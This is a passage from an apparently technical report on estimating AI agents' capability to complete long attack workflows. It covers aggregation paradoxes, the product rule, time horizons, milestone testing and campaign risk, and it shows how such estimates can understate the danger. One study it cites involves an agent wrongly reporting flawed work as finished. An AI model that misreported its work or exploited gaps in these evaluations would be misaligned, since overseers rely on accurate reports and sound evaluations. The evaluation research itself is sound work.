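| Over three categories | 45% | 50% |
| Over two categories (web and other) | 52.5% | 50% |

With the same task results, Model B scores higher overall than Model A only when cryptography and reverse engineering are separate categories, because each task in them then counts three times as much as a web task. An evaluator should choose the weights to fit the claim being evaluated, before seeing any scores. If the claim is about an attack through a company's website, the web score matters most, and Model A is the greater concern.

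Simpson's paradox is a more extreme reversal, in which one system does better in every category but worse overall. It can happen only if the two systems attempt different mixes of tasks, because otherwise each category has the same weight in both totals. Suppose Model C solves 56 of 80 easy tasks and 2 of 20 hard ones, for 58 percent overall. Model D solves 16 of 20 easy tasks and 16 of 80 hard ones, for 32 percent. Model D is better at easy tasks (80 percent against 70) and at hard ones (20 percent against 10), but its overall score makes it look much less capable. This could happen if two evaluators used different suites, or if a single evaluator left out every attempt that a model refused and the models refused different kinds of task.

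*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a reversal in real data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face compared openly available models on six benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models, scores in competition mathematics had a correlation of about +0.5 with scores on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. In a subset of 188 models that over-represents well-known ones, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao call this a Simpson's paradox driven by model size, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was still −0.63 in the subset and +0.32 in the full set after they adjusted for it. How the 188 models were selected probably matters too. Someone using mathematics scores to predict MuSR scores would make opposite predictions depending on which set they relied on.

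An average of two such benchmarks is a weak measure of either. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardized scores have correlation ρ, no positively weighted average of them can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For a correlation of −0.64, the limit is 0.42.

They also measure how many independent ways a benchmark has of telling models apart. They make a table of which models passed which tasks, subtract each task's average, and split the remaining variation into uncorrelated components. If component i accounts for a share λ_i of the variation, the effective dimensionality is

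ED = 1 / Σ λ_i²

The effective number of components equals 1 if a single component accounts for everything and 4 if four components contribute equally. For the leaderboard's six benchmark scores it is 1.7, so much of the evidence they seem to add is repeated.

Sha and Zhao warn that using category scores can inflate apparent dimensionality by up to five times. The evidence for that figure is thin because it comes from one benchmark of function calling (using software tools through structured commands), where the second component accounts for 26 percent of the variation by category and 5 percent by individual item. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the effect goes the other way. Its 14 subject categories have an effective dimensionality of 1.1, and its individual questions 6.8. One likely reason is that averaging many questions cancels out what is peculiar to each, leaving mostly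 general ability. Sha and Zhao also acknowledge that the figures for individual items tend to be too high. Category scores can either inflate or hide dimensionality, so evaluators need to check both levels.

Rankings of software agents also depend on how tasks are grouped. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, Sha and Zhao found that in 32 percent of agent pairs, the lower-ranked agent beat the higher-ranked one in at least one domain. On tasks from the astronomy library Astropy, the agent ranked third overall scored 77.3 percent, while the one ranked second scored 54.5 percent. Those percentages match 17 and 12 tasks out of 22, and with groups that small, some reversals will occur by chance.

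*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied over 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and estimated the sources of variation in their scores. The benchmark accounted for 43 percent of the variation, the model's submitter for about 9 percent, its architecture for 4 percent and its deployment type (such as chat tuning) for 2 percent. Most of the rest was interactions between these factors and unexplained variation. The 43 percent mainly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. These differences don't affect a ranking when every model takes every benchmark, but they badly distort comparisons between models that took different ones. The submitter's share probably reflects differences in training data and methods that the leaderboard doesn't record.

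When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models again by an estimate of general ability, only one model from the original top 1 percent stayed there, while about 90 percent stayed in the top tenth. Broad bands were therefore fairly stable even though the exact order at the top changed. They also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, and flexible statistical models could still fit the data well, which suggests that a benchmark's name is only a partial guide to which questions belong together.

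Neither study covers tests of dangerous capabilities. Grouping could well have larger effects in those tests, because dangerous capability suites often have only a few dozen tasks, and moving a handful to another category can noticeably change an average. Sha and Zhao could try different groupings because many benchmarks publish results for individual questions. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have good reasons to keep their tasks secret, but they could still number the tasks and publish the category and pass or fail result for each. Readers could then check whether the finding holds under a different grouping.

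## Estimating a workflow from scores on its steps

Evaluators often have a pass rate for each step of an attack but few or no successful runs of the whole attack. They usually estimate the success rate of the whole attack by multiplying the pass rates of its steps. If a break-in takes twenty steps and a model passes each one in 95 percent of isolated tests, the estimate is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The true figure could be much higher or lower, depending on whether the failures are concentrated on the same networks and on what the model does after a failure.

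### The product rule

The chance of completing all k steps is always

P(all k steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step k | steps 1 to k − 1)

where each factor after the first is the chance of completing a step given that the model has completed all the earlier ones. Isolated tests measure something else: the pass rates p₁, p₂, …, p_k from states that the evaluator prepared. The product rule puts these in place of the conditional rates:

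P(all k steps) ≈ p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

This estimate requires the transport assumption and independence, meaning that completing the earlier steps on a particular network doesn't change how likely the model is to complete the next step there. It also treats every failure as final.

An evaluator who has only the average step score shouldn't estimate a workflow's success rate by raising that average to the power k, the number of steps. The result is larger than the product of the separate step success rates unless all the rates are equal. For example, if nineteen steps never fail and one always does, the average is 95 percent and this method gives a success rate of about 36 percent, but the attack never works.

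Small differences between high step scores matter a lot in long workflows. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule around to find the number of steps a model can complete with probability s when each step succeeds with probability p:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If steps succeed independently, a model that passes 99 percent of them has a 50 percent chance (s = 0.5) of completing a 69-step workflow. A model that passes 99.9 percent has the same chance of completing 693 steps. These two models are hard to tell apart with an ordinary step test, because the weaker one has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 attempts in a row.

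### Limits that hold without independence

The limits for two tests on the same practice networks extend to any number of steps. If the rates hold in sequence, the share of cases in which the model completes all k steps lies between

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k − (k − 1)) and the smallest p.

The lower limit applies when no two steps fail on the same network. The upper limit applies when failures overlap as much as possible, so the hardest step alone determines it.

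If a model scores 0.95 on each of twenty steps, its success rate on the whole workflow can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. Suppose it is tested on twenty networks and each step fails on exactly one network. The model never completes an attack if every step fails on a different network, but it completes nineteen attacks out of twenty if all the steps fail on the same one.

As with two steps, high pass rates narrow the range. Twenty steps at 0.99 give an overall success rate between 80 and 99 percent, and the product, 82 percent, is close to the bottom. With unreliable models, the product can be a dangerously low estimate. If a model passes each of twenty steps half the time, multiplying gives about a one in a million chance of completing the whole attack, but the true rate would be 50 percent, the upper limit, if the same half of the networks were easy at every step. A safety argument that multiplies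 many middling scores into a tiny number therefore depends almost entirely on the steps being independent.

### Mixed difficulty

Real targets vary, and a badly run network tends to be weak in many places at once. Suppose that the model passes every step on half the networks and 90 percent of steps on the other half. Its average step rate is still 0.95, but its chance of completing twenty steps is

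½ × 1²⁰ + ½ × 0.9²⁰ = 0.56

The product rule's estimate of 36 percent is too low because it uses the average step success rate of 0.95, which applies to neither kind of network. When the success rates of different steps rise and fall together across targets, averaging them across targets before multiplying underestimates the chance of completing the workflow.

Evaluators can correct for this by multiplying the step success rates within each network and then averaging across networks, which requires several attempts at each step on each network. The estimate also depends on which networks the claim covers, because an attacker who can choose among many companies will look for the easy half, where this model always succeeds.

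### Recovery

The product rule also ignores retries. If a model has a 90 percent chance of success at each step, notices every failure and can retry once with the same chance, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Its chance of completing twenty steps then rises from 12 to 82 percent. The gain is much smaller if the model overlooks some failures or if a failed attempt makes the retry harder.

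| Failures the model notices | Success rate of the retry | Rate per step | Rate over twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No retry | 90% | 12% |
| Half | 90% | 94.5% | 32% |
| All | 50% | 95% | 36% |
| All | 90% | 99% | 82% |

Whether a retry is realistic depends on the step. An attacker whose program crashes on their own computer loses a few minutes, while a failed login may lock the account. An isolated test that allows only one attempt leaves out recovery, and a test that resets the environment after every failure makes recovery look easier than it is.

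### A test on chains of twenty subtasks

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that the software company Postman released in July, provides the most direct comparison of the product rule with complete runs. The researchers tested 19 models on simulated business services that other programs control through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands. A task typically opens with a failed request, such as one with an expired access token, and the model must fix the problem and report a result.

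The benchmark has 13 simulated worlds, each with its own sequence of subtasks. Wan and colleagues built each subtask from the state that a successful run had left, and included it both as a separate task and as part of a longer chain. The 241 single subtasks and 226 chains therefore share the same worlds and tools. Each model had five attempts at every task, for 44,362 runs in total. To pass, a model had to leave the service in the right state, with evidence that it had used the proper requests, and return an answer with every field correct.

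Models passed 92.9 percent of single subtasks and 74.4 percent of chains of twenty. Multiplying the single-subtask rates predicts 41.4 percent for those chains, 33 points too low. Differences between models or worlds can't explain the gap, because the prediction multiplies the rates separately for each model and world. For chains of two, the prediction (84.4 percent) almost matched the result (84.3 percent), though partly because large errors in individual worlds cancelled out.

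Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a model that handles the early part of a world well tends to handle the rest well. The other is that grading is selective. On a chain, the grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, so a model can skip some subtasks. Successful runs on chains of twenty made a median of 14 requests, fewer than one per subtask. Roughly, 41.4 percent over twenty steps corresponds to 95.7 percent per step, and seven steps at that rate would give about 74 percent. Selective grading could therefore account for the whole gap if only about seven subtasks in a typical chain affected the grade.

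The 74.4 percent rate also covers only nine worlds. Wan and colleagues excluded two others because no model passed their chains of twenty, and including them lowers the rate to 60.9 percent. The grader enforced intermediate steps most strictly in the excluded worlds, including some steps that the instructions didn't mention. A reference solution passed, so the chains were possible, but it isn't clear whether the models lacked the ability or the information to complete them.

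Even among the nine worlds, failures were concentrated in two, which had pass rates of 4.2 and 17.9 percent. That leaves an average of about 92 percent for the other seven, nearly the same as for single subtasks. In almost all the failed runs in those two worlds, the model put the service into the right state but then returned a wrong or incomplete answer. The failures seem to come from two particular obstacles more than from a small risk that adds up over twenty steps.

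The services are synthetic and respond the same way every time. No defender notices a suspicious request and changes the passwords, so the 33-point gap shouldn't be used as a correction factor for cyberattacks.

### Evidence that steps get harder in long runs

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that long runs fail faster than a constant error rate implies, and suggests this happens because agents seldom notice and undo an early mistake.

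Their evidence that success falls faster than the product rule predicts is mixed. They cite METR's finding that models in early 2025 succeeded at nearly all tasks that take people under four minutes and at fewer than 10 percent of those over four hours. But a constant failure rate fits these figures well. At such a rate, a model that succeeds half the time on 59-minute tasks, as the best one then did, would succeed 95 percent of the time on four-minute tasks and 6 percent of the time on four-hour tasks. They also propose that models fail to recover from mistakes, but the product rule already treats every mistake as fatal, so this can bring the success rate down to the product but not below it. Their better evidence is a study of web agents whose success fell from 40–50 percent to under 10 percent when the same task was placed inside a longer history of interaction, which made the task itself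 harder.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a tightly controlled task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. If it had been 99 percent accurate on every step, its accuracy on the whole task would have been 86 percent after 15 turns.

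To find out why accuracy fell over successive turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone explained some of the decline. The more errors they inserted into the history, the worse the models did on the next step. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and it affected larger models too.

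Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it reduces the chance of recovery but not the chance of a flawless run. If a failed attempt left in context cuts a model's chance of success on the retry from 90 to 50 percent, the twenty-step workflow in the table succeeds 36 percent of the time instead of 82 percent.

Models that reason before answering didn't show self-conditioning. When the task required many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four. Self-conditioning is therefore probably a smaller concern for the reasoning models that evaluators mostly test now.

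Reasoning hasn't removed the effect of length, however. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. Each short task was identical to the first half of a longer one. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87 percent) when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 (72 percent) when it continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, with tasks of 48 and 96 steps, the corresponding drop was 31.5 percentage points.

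The transport assumption clearly fails here. Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more steps seems to have lowered performance further. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. Evaluators who start tests from prepared milestones should expect their results to be inflated in the same way.

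### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a failure. In the arithmetic tasks, every step has to be right. A model working with Postman's simulated services can send a bad request, read the error message and try again. The grader also ignores many of the intermediate results.

The tasks also get longer in different ways. Zhao's longer tasks came with longer lists, which caused much of the difficulty, while a chain on APIFlow-Bench states one compressed goal however many subtasks it involves. The models matter too, since Zhao used two fairly small ones and most of the 19 that Wan and colleagues tested are more capable.

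A real intrusion has some of each. Error messages allow the attacker to retry, but alarms may be irreversible, and the output of every command adds to what the model has to read. Nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger, so an evaluator who wants to use the product rule should check it on the workflow in question. One fairly easy check follows from Zhao's design. The evaluator picks a point partway through the workflow and compares the share of full runs that are still correct there with the pass rate for the same stretch tested alone. A lower rate in the full runs means that the product is too high for that stretch. The check works even when no run reaches the end, as long as some reach the chosen point.

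### Time horizons and the constant-hazard model

METR's time horizon is another way to estimate performance on longer work from results on separate tasks. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes, not how long the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

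The suite behind the measurements up to May 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR paid professionals to attempt them and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29 percent of tasks without usable timings, it relied on expert estimates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note in their reanalysis. METR then runs each model about six times per task and fits a curve to its success probability p on tasks that take a person time t:

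log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β), the t at which the fitted p equals 0.5. The 80 percent horizon is the t at which p equals 0.8 on the same curve.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with a direct link to the product rule. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, which survival analysts call a constant hazard. With a 50 percent horizon of T₅₀, its success rate is then

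S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, as if the task were two independent halves that both had to succeed. A model with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. T₅₀, the 50 percent horizon, works like a radioactive half-life, and the horizon for success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon for success rate q. The 80 percent horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth.

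*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, reported 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. This gap is wider than a constant hazard predicts because success rates fall more gradually with task length, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones than predicted.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the hypothesis. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data. The curve has the form exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where κ = 1 means a constant hazard and κ < 1 means a declining one. The estimates of κ for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

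Zhao shows that the curve can't support that conclusion either, again because tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks give a model a 50 percent chance of surviving each hour, and the other half a 95 percent chance. The average success rate is 72.5 percent on one-hour tasks, 57.6 percent on two-hour tasks and 49.1 percent on three-hour tasks. The survival rate appears to rise from 79 percent in the second hour to 85 percent in the third, even though the hazard is constant within every task, because the long tasks that the model completes are mostly easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

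Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Zhao applied this to METR's records and found no evidence of a declining hazard. For nine of the ten strongest models in the newer suite, the main analysis suggested that the hazard rises, but this result disappeared for all ten when Zhao used only tasks with real human timings. The apparent rise could also mean that tasks rated as longer are harder from the first minute. Data on final success alone generally can't settle this, since they don't show how a run was going before it ended. The constant-hazard model is still a convenient baseline, but its originator no longer defends it and nobody has established what should replace it.

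### What a horizon implies about a workflow

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon one-fifth as long, and an attack consists of ten tasks that would each take a person two hours. METR's curve gives the model a 45 percent chance of success if the attack is treated as one 20-hour task, but only 21 percent if the 86 percent chance of completing each two-hour task is multiplied across all ten. Under a constant hazard, both methods would give 42 percent.

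Reading the curve at 20 hours assumes that the attack resembles the 20-hour tasks in METR's suite. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task in the suite is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. Many attacks probably fall between those two examples.

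Multiplying success rates assumes that success on one task is independent of success on the next. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50 percent, and it would complete two unrelated tasks in a row 25 percent of the time. But if the second task is always as hard for the model as the first, it would complete both with probability ⅓ + ⅓ × 0.25, or about 42 percent. Over ten tasks, the success rate would be about 0.1 percent if the tasks are unrelated and about 33 percent if they are all equally hard for the model.

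Neither calculation includes the work of connecting the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with the inputs supplied, and the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. The human times are also for people new to the project, so a "two-hour task" may take an expert who already knows the project less than two hours.

For the strongest models, the horizon itself is uncertain. METR warned in May 2026 that its suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Under a constant hazard, the model's chance of completing a 20-hour workflow could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 81 percent. Errors in the human timings add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*,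 calculates that a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 but hardly change the doubling time.

The same proportional increase in horizon can also require different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equal in difficulty for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An evaluator who uses a horizon to estimate success on the steps of an attack should look at success rates on tasks about as long as those steps, since a single fitted line can miss a range where difficulty barely changes with length.

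METR extended its tests in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. A time horizon measured on tasks that a computer can score could therefore be far too optimistic for a workflow where the model must decide what is worth doing.

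## Testing from prepared milestones when whole runs almost never succeed

Running a whole workflow repeatedly and counting the successes is impractical when success is rare. If a model completes an attack once in 10,000 runs on average, an evaluator who does 10,000 runs still has a 37 percent chance of seeing no successes. At three hours per run, those runs would take more than three years of continuous testing on one machine.

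A few dozen failed runs can't rule out a success rate high enough to matter. If all 40 runs fail, an evaluator can be 97.5 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 9 percent. But even a rate of 1 in 10,000 can matter, because an attacker who makes 5,000 independent attempts would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### The milestone method

In 2024 Mary Phuong's team at Google DeepMind got around this problem by testing parts of a task separately. The evaluator lists, in order, the milestones that a successful run has to pass through. For each milestone, someone sets up the environment as if the agent had already reached the previous one, usually by following a human-written solution up to that point. The agent then tries several times to reach the milestone being tested. The success rates are multiplied to estimate the rate for the whole task, as in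 the product rule, and the prepared states are meant to make each factor the conditional rate that the rule requires.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one 5 percent of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 runs. In 100 whole runs, about 95 would end before the first milestone and only five would test the second. The evaluator would probably see no complete success. With 100 tests at each milestone, the evaluator would see about five successes at each, and multiplying the two success rates would give an estimate fairly close to 1 in 400. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the milestones are all necessary and come in a fixed order, the variance of this estimate is never larger than the variance from the same number of whole runs. In this example it is about a tenth as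 large.

Shah and colleagues recommend milestones for a different reason: milestones show gradual improvement. A pass-or-fail score can stay at zero through several generations of models and then jump.

### Forty failures and a bound of 1 in 2,700

One of the tasks in Phuong's study, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Forty failures can't show that success is impossible, so the team calculated an upper bound instead of multiplying the four observed success rates, which would give zero. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation, which starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely at each milestone (a uniform prior), then updates on the ten failures and combines the four results. The reported result was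 a 97.5 percent probability that the chance of success in one complete trial was below 1 in 2,700.

No single milestone could justify such a low figure, because ten failures at one milestone still allow a success rate of up to about 28 percent there under the same prior. The combined bound is much lower because the calculation treats the four rates as unrelated, which makes it unlikely that all of them are near the top of their ranges at once.

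Some of the bound also comes from the priors. For a task with ten milestones, a uniform prior on each gives a 97.5 percent bound of about 0.8 percent before anyone runs a test. An evaluator could therefore make a model look safer by dividing the task into more milestones. Publishing the bound from the priors alone would let readers see how much the testing added.

### The fallback: an expert picks the next step

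When the agent couldn't get past a milestone, Phuong's team used a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N possible responses and sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first response that seems likely to make progress, and the agent continues from there.

The method then converts the expert's help into a probability. Picking the response in position i costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information, so the estimated chance that the agent would have completed the task alone is

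P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

with one factor for each step. Picking the first response halves the estimate, picking the second divides it by 6, and picking the third divides it by 12.

### An audit of both methods

Højmark and colleagues tested the two methods on ten tasks that models could complete often enough to measure the success rate directly. The tasks involved running code, using a terminal and solving logic or maths problems, and most had two or three milestones. GPT-4o attempted the harder ones and GPT-3.5 the easier ones. They ran each task from start to finish 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times.

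The whole runs were graded in two ways. Under strict grading, the agent had to submit the right value at every milestone, in order, as well as the right final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The table shows results for six of the ten tasks and the average for all ten.

| Task | Whole runs, strict grading | Whole runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
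|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 46% | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Quantities of freon | 58% | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 38% | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 27% | 29% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Changing a program twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Average of all ten | 46% | 58% | 44% | 3% |

Under strict grading, only one of the ten measured rates fell outside the milestone method's 97.5 percent interval. When only the final answer counted, seven did, and in every case the milestone estimate was too low. Two of those seven were only just outside the interval, which could be due to chance, but the gaps for the scavenger hunt and the freon task were 35 to 40 percentage points.

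The one failure under strict grading is important because it came on the only task with a low success rate, which is the kind of task the method is meant for. The interval's upper end was 0.3 percent, and the measured rate was 1 percent. But the measured rate comes from a single success in 100 runs, which would happen about a quarter of the time if the true rate were 0.3 percent, so the failure could be due to chance. The audit therefore shows that the method can work for tasks that agents complete fairly often, but not how well it works when they succeed once in 10,000 runs.

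The audit also tested the method under more favorable conditions than the original procedure. Højmark and colleagues started each later milestone from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one, whereas the original procedure used a human-written solution. Their good results therefore don't show that human-prepared states are realistic.

### Why alternative routes make the estimate too low

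In the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 100 runs ended with the right answer even though the agent hadn't submitted every intermediate value correctly. The agent may have skipped a puzzle or guessed in some of these runs, and may have submitted a value wrongly in others. The milestone method counts all 33 runs as failures.

An agent can also skip the milestones in an attack. If they lead through a flaw in a web server, the agent might instead find the administrator's password in a public backup. If it completes the attack this way in 1 percent of runs, the true success rate is at least 1 percent, even if the product of the milestone rates is much lower. Running more tests from the listed milestones narrows the interval around that product but doesn't account for the missed route.

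Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow as tasks become more complex. For example, an agent debugging a large program may be able to fix the faults in many orders, but any fixed list of milestones would cover only one.

### Why the expert method does worse

The expert method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. It gave a higher estimate for the program-changing task, which the agent almost never completed, than for the freon task, which the agent completed 91 percent of the time.

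The main fault of the expert estimate is that every step at least halves it, even when nearly any response would do. In the doubling task, the agent only had to submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on for eight steps. It succeeded in 96 percent of runs, but the expert estimate was 0.4 percent, the result of eight halvings (1/256). Adding ten trivial steps to any task, such as printing "hello world", would divide its estimate by at least 1,024 but would hardly change the agent's real chance of success.

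No formula for converting bits into probabilities can fix this, because an easy task with enough trivial steps takes as many bits as a short, hard one, and the formula would have to give both the same success rate. Expert best-of-N is still useful for finding what a model can do with a little help, and it works on tasks without clear milestones. But an expert has to read several responses at every step, and the resulting probability shouldn't be used in a safety argument.

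### How risk grows over a campaign

The bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to one complete trial. For a campaign of many attempts, the risk also depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work this out for a task with k milestones, each of which the agent passes with probability p. They count attempts at single milestones, so a complete trial can use several of the campaign's B attempts.

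Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the start. This could happen if the defenders notice each failed step, wipe the affected machines and change the passwords. The agent then needs k successes in a row. There are about B points in the campaign at which such a streak could begin, and each has probability p^k, so the campaign succeeds with probability of about

B p^k

Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, as a programmer keeps working code when the next function fails. It needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the probability is about

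(Bp)^k / k!

The first approximation holds when B p^k is small, and the second when Bp is small.

If a task has four milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a campaign of 100 attempts has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of completing it under full reset and about a 1 in 240,000 chance under full retention. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance under full reset but multiplies the chance under full retention by 16. With a success rate of 1 percent per milestone and 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 1 in 100,000 under full reset and 99 percent under full retention.

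Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then reanalysed the forty failures on "Implement paper". They could conclude with 97.5 percent confidence that campaign risk stays below 1 percent for up to 185 attempts under full reset, but for only 10 under full retention. (The figure of 185 needed a computer-assisted proof, and a simpler formula gives 169.) An agent that writes software normally keeps its files after a failure, so the limit of 10 is probably more realistic for this task.

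The limit under full reset is 166 complete trials. Dividing 1 percent by the original bound of 1 in 2,700 gives only 27. The figures differ because the original bound assumes uniform priors, while the new one limits how often the testing procedure would wrongly approve an agent, whatever the agent's true success rates.

Additional testing helps much more under full reset than under full retention. The table assumes that the agent fails every test at four milestones. It shows how many attempts the simpler formula allows under full reset, and the exact limit under full retention.

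| Failures at each milestone | Attempts allowed, full reset | Attempts allowed, full retention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

To show that the risk from a million-attempt campaign is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need to observe about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. With full retention, the evaluator needs more tests than the attacker has attempts, so milestone testing is no longer practical.

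Many workflows fall between the two extremes. An attacker might need three uninterrupted steps to get an administrator's password, which they then keep permanently, and one more step to encrypt the files. In a long campaign, the attacker will almost certainly complete the encryption step by retrying, so the risk depends mostly on the first three steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when successes are rare and budgets are large, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among those three steps.

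### The transport assumption

All these limits depend on the transport assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues define it to mean that the agent's chance of passing the next milestone during the campaign is no higher than its chance from the prepared state. This must hold whatever has happened so far in the campaign, not just on average.

Multiplying the success rates at each milestone can underestimate how often an agent completes a whole attack if a hidden cause affects every milestone. Suppose that 1 percent of companies use the same administrator password on every machine and that the agent always guesses it. At these companies the agent passes both milestones of a two-step attack, and everywhere else it fails both. An evaluator who draws a new company for every test will measure a success rate of 1 percent at each milestone. Multiplying these rates predicts that the agent completes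 the attack at 1 company in 10,000, but the true figure is 1 in 100 because an agent that passes the first milestone always passes the second.

If hidden causes can link the milestones in any way, the method loses its whole advantage. Forty milestone failures are then no stronger evidence than forty failed whole runs, and the upper bound on the chance that a complete trial succeeds rises from 1 in 2,700 to about 9 percent. The assumption can also fail for other reasons, such as an agent learning from its failures during the campaign.

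Milestone tests can't detect these problems because they measure only what happens from the prepared states. Other experiments show that the starting state can greatly affect results. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents the same requests from two starting points: a clean project, and one that another agent had worked on and wrongly reported as finished. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower from the second starting point. The agents' ranking also changed. GLM-5.3-Flash beat Qwen-3.8-Flash by 69 percent to 51 percent from the clean project but lost by 15 percent to 31 percent from the inherited one.

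The agents usually looked at the inherited work but left its mistakes in place. In 59 to 88 percent of the failed runs on DeepSWE, depending on the agent, exactly the same checks failed at the end as at the start. Such flaws are easy to miss because the typical inherited project already passed 98.4 percent of the checks, and such a project could well pass a milestone. The drop is probably larger than an evaluator would see in practice, because Li and colleagues kept only projects they knew were faulty.

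Prepared states that are too clean make an agent look more capable than it is, which is a safe error when estimating an upper bound. Underestimating it is more dangerous. An agent that has broken into a network by itself may have mapped it, written its own tools and noted how the company chooses passwords. A human-prepared state may contain none of this, and the agent would then do worse in the test than in a real attack.

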